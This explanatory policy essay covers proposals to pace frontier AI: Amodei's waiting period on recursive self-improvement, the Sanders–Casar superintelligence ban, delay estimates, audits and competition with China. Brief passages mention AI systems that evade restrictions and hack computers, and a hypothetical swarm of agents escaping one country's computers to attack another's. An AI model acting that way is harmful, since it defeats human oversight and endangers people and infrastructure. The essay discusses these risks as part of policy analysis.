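David Sacks accepts voluntary restraint by AI companies. He welcomed the White House accord but opposes Amodei's framework, which he compared to a motor-vehicle office for AI. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, notes that Sacks has also become sceptical of recursive self-improvement, and thinks he favours using more computing power for products and less for a process that could get out of control. If Leicht is right, Sacks and Amodei disagree more about whether an official should be able to make companies hold back than about whether companies should hold back at all.

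President Trump treats AI as a race that the United States must win against China. His administration named its July 2025 AI plan *Winning the Race*. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Washington called the pacing idea a hoax after Amodei's September essay. The accord Trump announced later that month fits his concern about the American lead, because companies could quickly drop a voluntary precaution if China seemed to be catching up.

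Parekh writes that Nvidia's Jensen Huang disagreed with the September plan that several other chief executives endorsed. Nvidia sells the chips AI developers use for research, so it could lose sales in a slowdown.

Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher whom Willison (2026) quoted in June, also opposes slowing down. He wants recursive self-improvement to be open to as many people as possible. He objected that Anthropic, then the top-ranked developer, used its best model for frontier research while trying to stop others from doing the same. Howard argued that if Anthropic really wanted to slow the frontier, it would keep its best model out of its own research and let everyone else use it. The frontier would still move under this rule, since a rival could use the model to overtake Anthropic. But Howard's complaint shows why people are suspicious of a slowdown that the leader designs for itself.

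### The Sanders–Casar bill

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called Sanders the first prominent American politician to demand an outright ban on superintelligence.

According to Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill would permanently ban the development and deployment of superintelligence. They define superintelligence as AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The bill would also pause other advanced AI development until a new federal agency had set rules and a process for reviewing models. Companies that broke the law would face a "corporate death penalty", and individuals up to 20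 years in prison.

This bill would begin with a halt that lasts until a system of review is working. If the agency needed five years to agree on how to review a model, the halt would last five years. Westover's doubts about safety cases suggest that agreement could take a long time.

The ban also covers any system with even one of six "precursor" traits that "could lead to" superintelligence. These include the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research and the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) points out that the bill's sponsors have said today's models can do both. The bill would prohibit anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying such a system, even inside a company, and people could face criminal penalties for reckless as well as intentional violations.

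Reason's reading is hard to avoid. Lawyers might argue over whether current models "greatly" accelerate research, but the word "automate" has no such qualifier. The sponsors may not mind if the ban covers models still in development, since they want to pause that work. A ban on possession goes much further, because a business could break the law by continuing to run a model it already uses. The sponsors' summary suggests a milder rule, under which the agency would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities. The text would need an exception for this, because a company can't remove capabilities from a model it isn't allowed to possess.

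Some people who want strict regulation reject the bill. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus told the Senate in 2023 that the country needed an AI agency, and he thinks a temporary pause, perhaps for several years, may be necessary. But in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Marcus (2026) opposes a permanent ban by the United States alone.

In November Casar proposed a "skinny bill" that would ban only recursive self-improvement, and he thought it might win some Republican support. The bill would have to define recursive self-improvement, which the September bill mentions once without defining.

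### What Amodei means by pacing

Amodei wrote in September that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Under pacing, companies would take enough time to make their models safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. In November he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He gave three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes people can build AI safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

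Amodei's fourth principle for legislation, which Lifland (2026) quotes at length in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. Amodei describes a spectrum that runs from routine jobs companies have given AI for years, such as writing code to filter data, to a model building its own successor without any human intervention or understanding, which he considers dangerous. He proposes a waiting period during which a developer couldn't use a significantly more capable model to improve the capabilities of future ones. The period would start at perhaps 60 to 90 days, and a government agency could lengthen it substantially. Meanwhile, the developer could continue its research with older models.

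The fifth principle, pacing the frontier, comes closer to stopping development. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, quotes Amodei's call for blocking models that reach certain capability thresholds "without corresponding improvements in safety and security". The block could apply to training as well as deployment, in which case developers could not train the next model while safety research was stalled. They would presumably have to show that safety had improved enough, and could face the same difficulty of proof that Westover describes. Amodei would regard this as a condition that companies can meet, but a critic can fairly call it a halt of unknown length.

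Anthropic is trying weaker versions of these ideas on itself. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use the model for research to make later models more capable, though safety and security work can go ahead. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that this wait could grow over time. Anthropic has also delayed the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Parekh reports that it has paused general releases of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve.

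Anthropic's shares rose by about 8 percent in early trading after it announced that it was delaying the release of its next AI model. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the delay came amid growing criticism of the company from AI safety advocates, who were once its closest allies.

Amodei's speed limit would fall far short of stopping AI, according to the AI Futures Project's estimates. Lifland used the group's model to estimate how long each measure would delay both AI that fully automates AI research and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work.

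| Measure | Delay to fully automated AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | about 3.5 to 5 months |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait, if kept up throughout | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |

Lifland estimates that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because Anthropic's other research would continue in the meantime. All these figures are medians from very wide ranges, and they come from a forecasting model rather than experience. Still, they suggest that the length of a delay is a poor guide to how much it slows AI development.

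Mowshowitz objects to the belief, which underlies both principles, that companies can make the risks very small by running their operations well and being moderately cautious. He accepts that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but complains that Amodei asserts without argument that the same approach will work as AI becomes far more powerful. He also thinks Amodei has to believe this, because only this belief could justify Anthropic's strategy of competing at the frontier to set a good example. That competition encourages other companies to speed up. If Mowshowitz is right, a 90-day wait might delay a disaster by only a few months. Amodei's best evidence is that researchers learn a great deal from current models, but this doesn't show that they will learn enough in the time a speed limit would give them.

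The word "pacing" also covers very different plans. Dean Ball, who signed the employees' open letter on pacing, said that he and most signatories he knew had in mind a temporary slowdown to a rate still much faster than today's (quoted in Mowshowitz, *The Pacing of the Frontier*). *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines pacing as moderating when AI above a given level of capability is developed, which could include waiting for decades. Westover's options include cutting the computing power that companies use for AI research and development to zero. Sceptics who suspect that pacing means a halt would be right about that option, though not about what Amodei and Ball have in mind.

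### A 90-day review

Suppose a new model can complete 27-hour tasks and has to wait 90 days for a safety review. At METR's doubling time of about 3.6 months, or 110 days, the length of tasks that frontier models can complete would grow by a factor of 2^(90/110), or about 1.8, during the review. Rivals that didn't have to wait could then offer models that complete tasks of about 48 hours.

How much waiting harms the company depends on which other companies also wait and whether it can keep working during the review. The table is based on the assumptions that the trend continues and that all the companies start at the same level.

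| What the review stops | If every company waits | If only one company waits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sale of the new model | Customers get each model 90 days late, but no company gains on another | It stays about 1.8-fold behind its rivals |
| All development, with a 90-day review after every 90 days of work | Task length grows about 3.2-fold a year instead of tenfold | It falls about 3.2-fold behind in one year and tenfold behind in two |

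A review that only delays sales makes each advance reach the market 90 days later but doesn't slow the pace of progress. Companies would keep improving their internal models, so the public would see less of what the most capable systems can do. A review that stops all work halves the pace, because the company makes progress only half the time. Amodei's waiting period would fall between the two, because research could continue, but without the newest model's help.

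Fortune (2026) reported that in June Anthropic supported a pause only if several well-resourced developers in several countries stopped under the same conditions. The difference between the last two columns helps explain why. A law could impose the same wait on every American developer, whereas companies that arranged it among themselves would risk an antitrust suit.

The example overstates how far a well-run review would set a company back. Evaluators with access during training could do much of the work before the model was finished, and the company might then wait only two weeks for the rest. At METR's rate, the frontier would grow by about 9 percent in that time.

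### Whether audits can be kept apart from pacing

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but was writing for himself, distinguishes risk evaluation from capability restraint in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026). Risk evaluation is the ability to track and forecast risk, and capability restraint is the ability to hold AI development back when safety requires it. Audits are part of risk evaluation, and a state or country can have them without limiting the pace of AI development, as Illinois will.

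Limits on pace are much harder to have without audits. Leicht distinguishes three kinds, and each needs a different sort of check:

- **Input limits** restrict resources such as computing power. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, want companies to disclose how they divide their computing power and an independent auditor to verify the figures. They roughly estimate that holding research on new capabilities to 15 percent of the total from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, a runaway burst of AI progress, by a year.
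- **Speed limits** allow only so much progress at a time. To enforce Amodei's waiting period, an evaluator would have to check when a company finished a model and when its researchers started using it.
- **Safety gates** require a model to meet a standard before development continues.

Only a safety gate makes development depend on an auditor's opinion of whether a model is safe. For the other two, auditors mostly check quantities and dates, which they can do without deciding how dangerous AI is. Leicht adds that someone could oppose all substantive safety regulation and still support pacing, because it gives society time to adapt.

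The law can therefore require audits without limiting the pace of development, but audits do make such a limit easier to introduce. Congress could add a limit to an existing audit system much faster than it could build a system from nothing. Audit findings can also strengthen calls for a ban. The day after METR published its estimate that Anthropic's pace had doubled, Casar posted "Ban RSI". He had already introduced his bill with Sanders, so the report gave him a new reason for a position he already held. Opponents of a halt are right that scrutiny can help its supporters, but to prevent this they would have to keep the public from learning how fast AI is advancing.

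Refusing scrutiny might also make a crude halt more likely. Leicht expects politicians to want to slow AI down soon, because of its speed or because of more harmful incidents. If nobody has prepared a workable method, he thinks, they may shut down a company or two, or ban the deployment of new models. This prediction could easily be wrong. But officials have more options in an emergency if they can check what a company is doing as well as order it to stop.

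### Competition with China

American diplomacy hasn't yet produced anything that would let the United States and China slow down together. During Xi Jinping's state visit in September, the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei praised. Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks included this.

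A hotline could help if a swarm of agents escaped from one country's computers and attacked the other's, but it doesn't limit what either side may train, and it doesn't let anyone inspect a data centre. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* describes a joint slowdown as an "extremely complex process of AI arms control". Verifying a slowdown might require more thorough audits than are possible today.

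How much scrutiny would reduce America's lead over China depends on the kind of scrutiny. An auditor who only reports takes up some staff time but delays nothing. According to Parekh's summary, Amodei thinks American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China. A 90-day delay in selling models would use up a quarter to half of that lead, but only once, because research would continue. The government could presumably still use the newest models for defence. If companies had to stop all work half the time, they would lose six months of progress every year, and the lead would be gone in one to two years.

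That calculation assumes that Chinese companies would keep up their present speed without American help, which Lifland and colleagues doubt. Chinese developers train some models on the output of American ones and could steal American methods, so slower American progress would leave them less to copy. Westover therefore thinks the lead is larger than it looks. But nobody has measured how much Chinese progress depends on copying, and Kimi K3 came close to the best American models in July, so it would be risky to plan a long slowdown on the assumption that China would slow down too.

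Amodei wants tighter controls on exporting chips to China, so that American companies have more time to be careful. Mowshowitz agrees that the United States has other ways of restraining China and enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions. Leicht thinks politicians no longer accept competition with China as reason enough to leave American AI alone.

Lifland draws a more drastic conclusion from the same short lead. He thinks making AI safe would take many years of slower progress, far more than the lead allows, so the United States needs a deal with China. He would pause American AI research and development as soon as possible to show that the country is serious, and then negotiate. If the talks failed, development would resume as slowly as it could without losing to China. A sacrifice now would be more convincing than a promise to stop later, as Westover also argues. But China could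 use the pause to catch up, which would weaken the United States' position in the talks.

The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that there was "zero chance" of a slowdown even without China, because Elon Musk would never agree to one. Musk later supported Amodei's plan, but he has so far had to give up little by doing so.

### The complaint that audits bless a race that should stop

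People who want development to stop have their own reason to distrust audits. Westover warns that if auditors rely on unproven methods and face pressure to approve, companies will "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval". A minister or customer who sees that a model has passed may stop asking whether anyone should have built it. Because auditors have no clear standard to follow, they could also treat companies differently for reasons unrelated to safety.

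The researcher Katja Grace thinks people in AI policy worry far too much about regulating badly. In *Live disagreements with people around me* (2026), she argues that the harm from stopping AI too much is tiny compared with the harm from stopping it too little. She also thinks a halt is unlikely to last extremely long, because people wouldn't forget a technology with such large benefits. Her comparison is persuasive for a worldwide halt if the chance of catastrophe is more than very small, but weaker for a halt in one country, which might leave the danger in place and change only who builds the technology.

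Supporters of audits can reply that without them, companies would keep racing with less oversight, and the public would know less about what they were doing. Lifland wants a pause, yet he supports compulsory risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators. He also thinks the government should be able to block dangerous models, despite "many huge problems" with such decisions, because the alternative is to trust companies to weigh the public's interests against their own.

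This reply works better for audits like METR's November report on Anthropic, which could hardly serve as a seal of approval, than for a certificate showing only that a model passed. Auditors can reduce the danger by refusing to give an overall pass when their methods can't support one.
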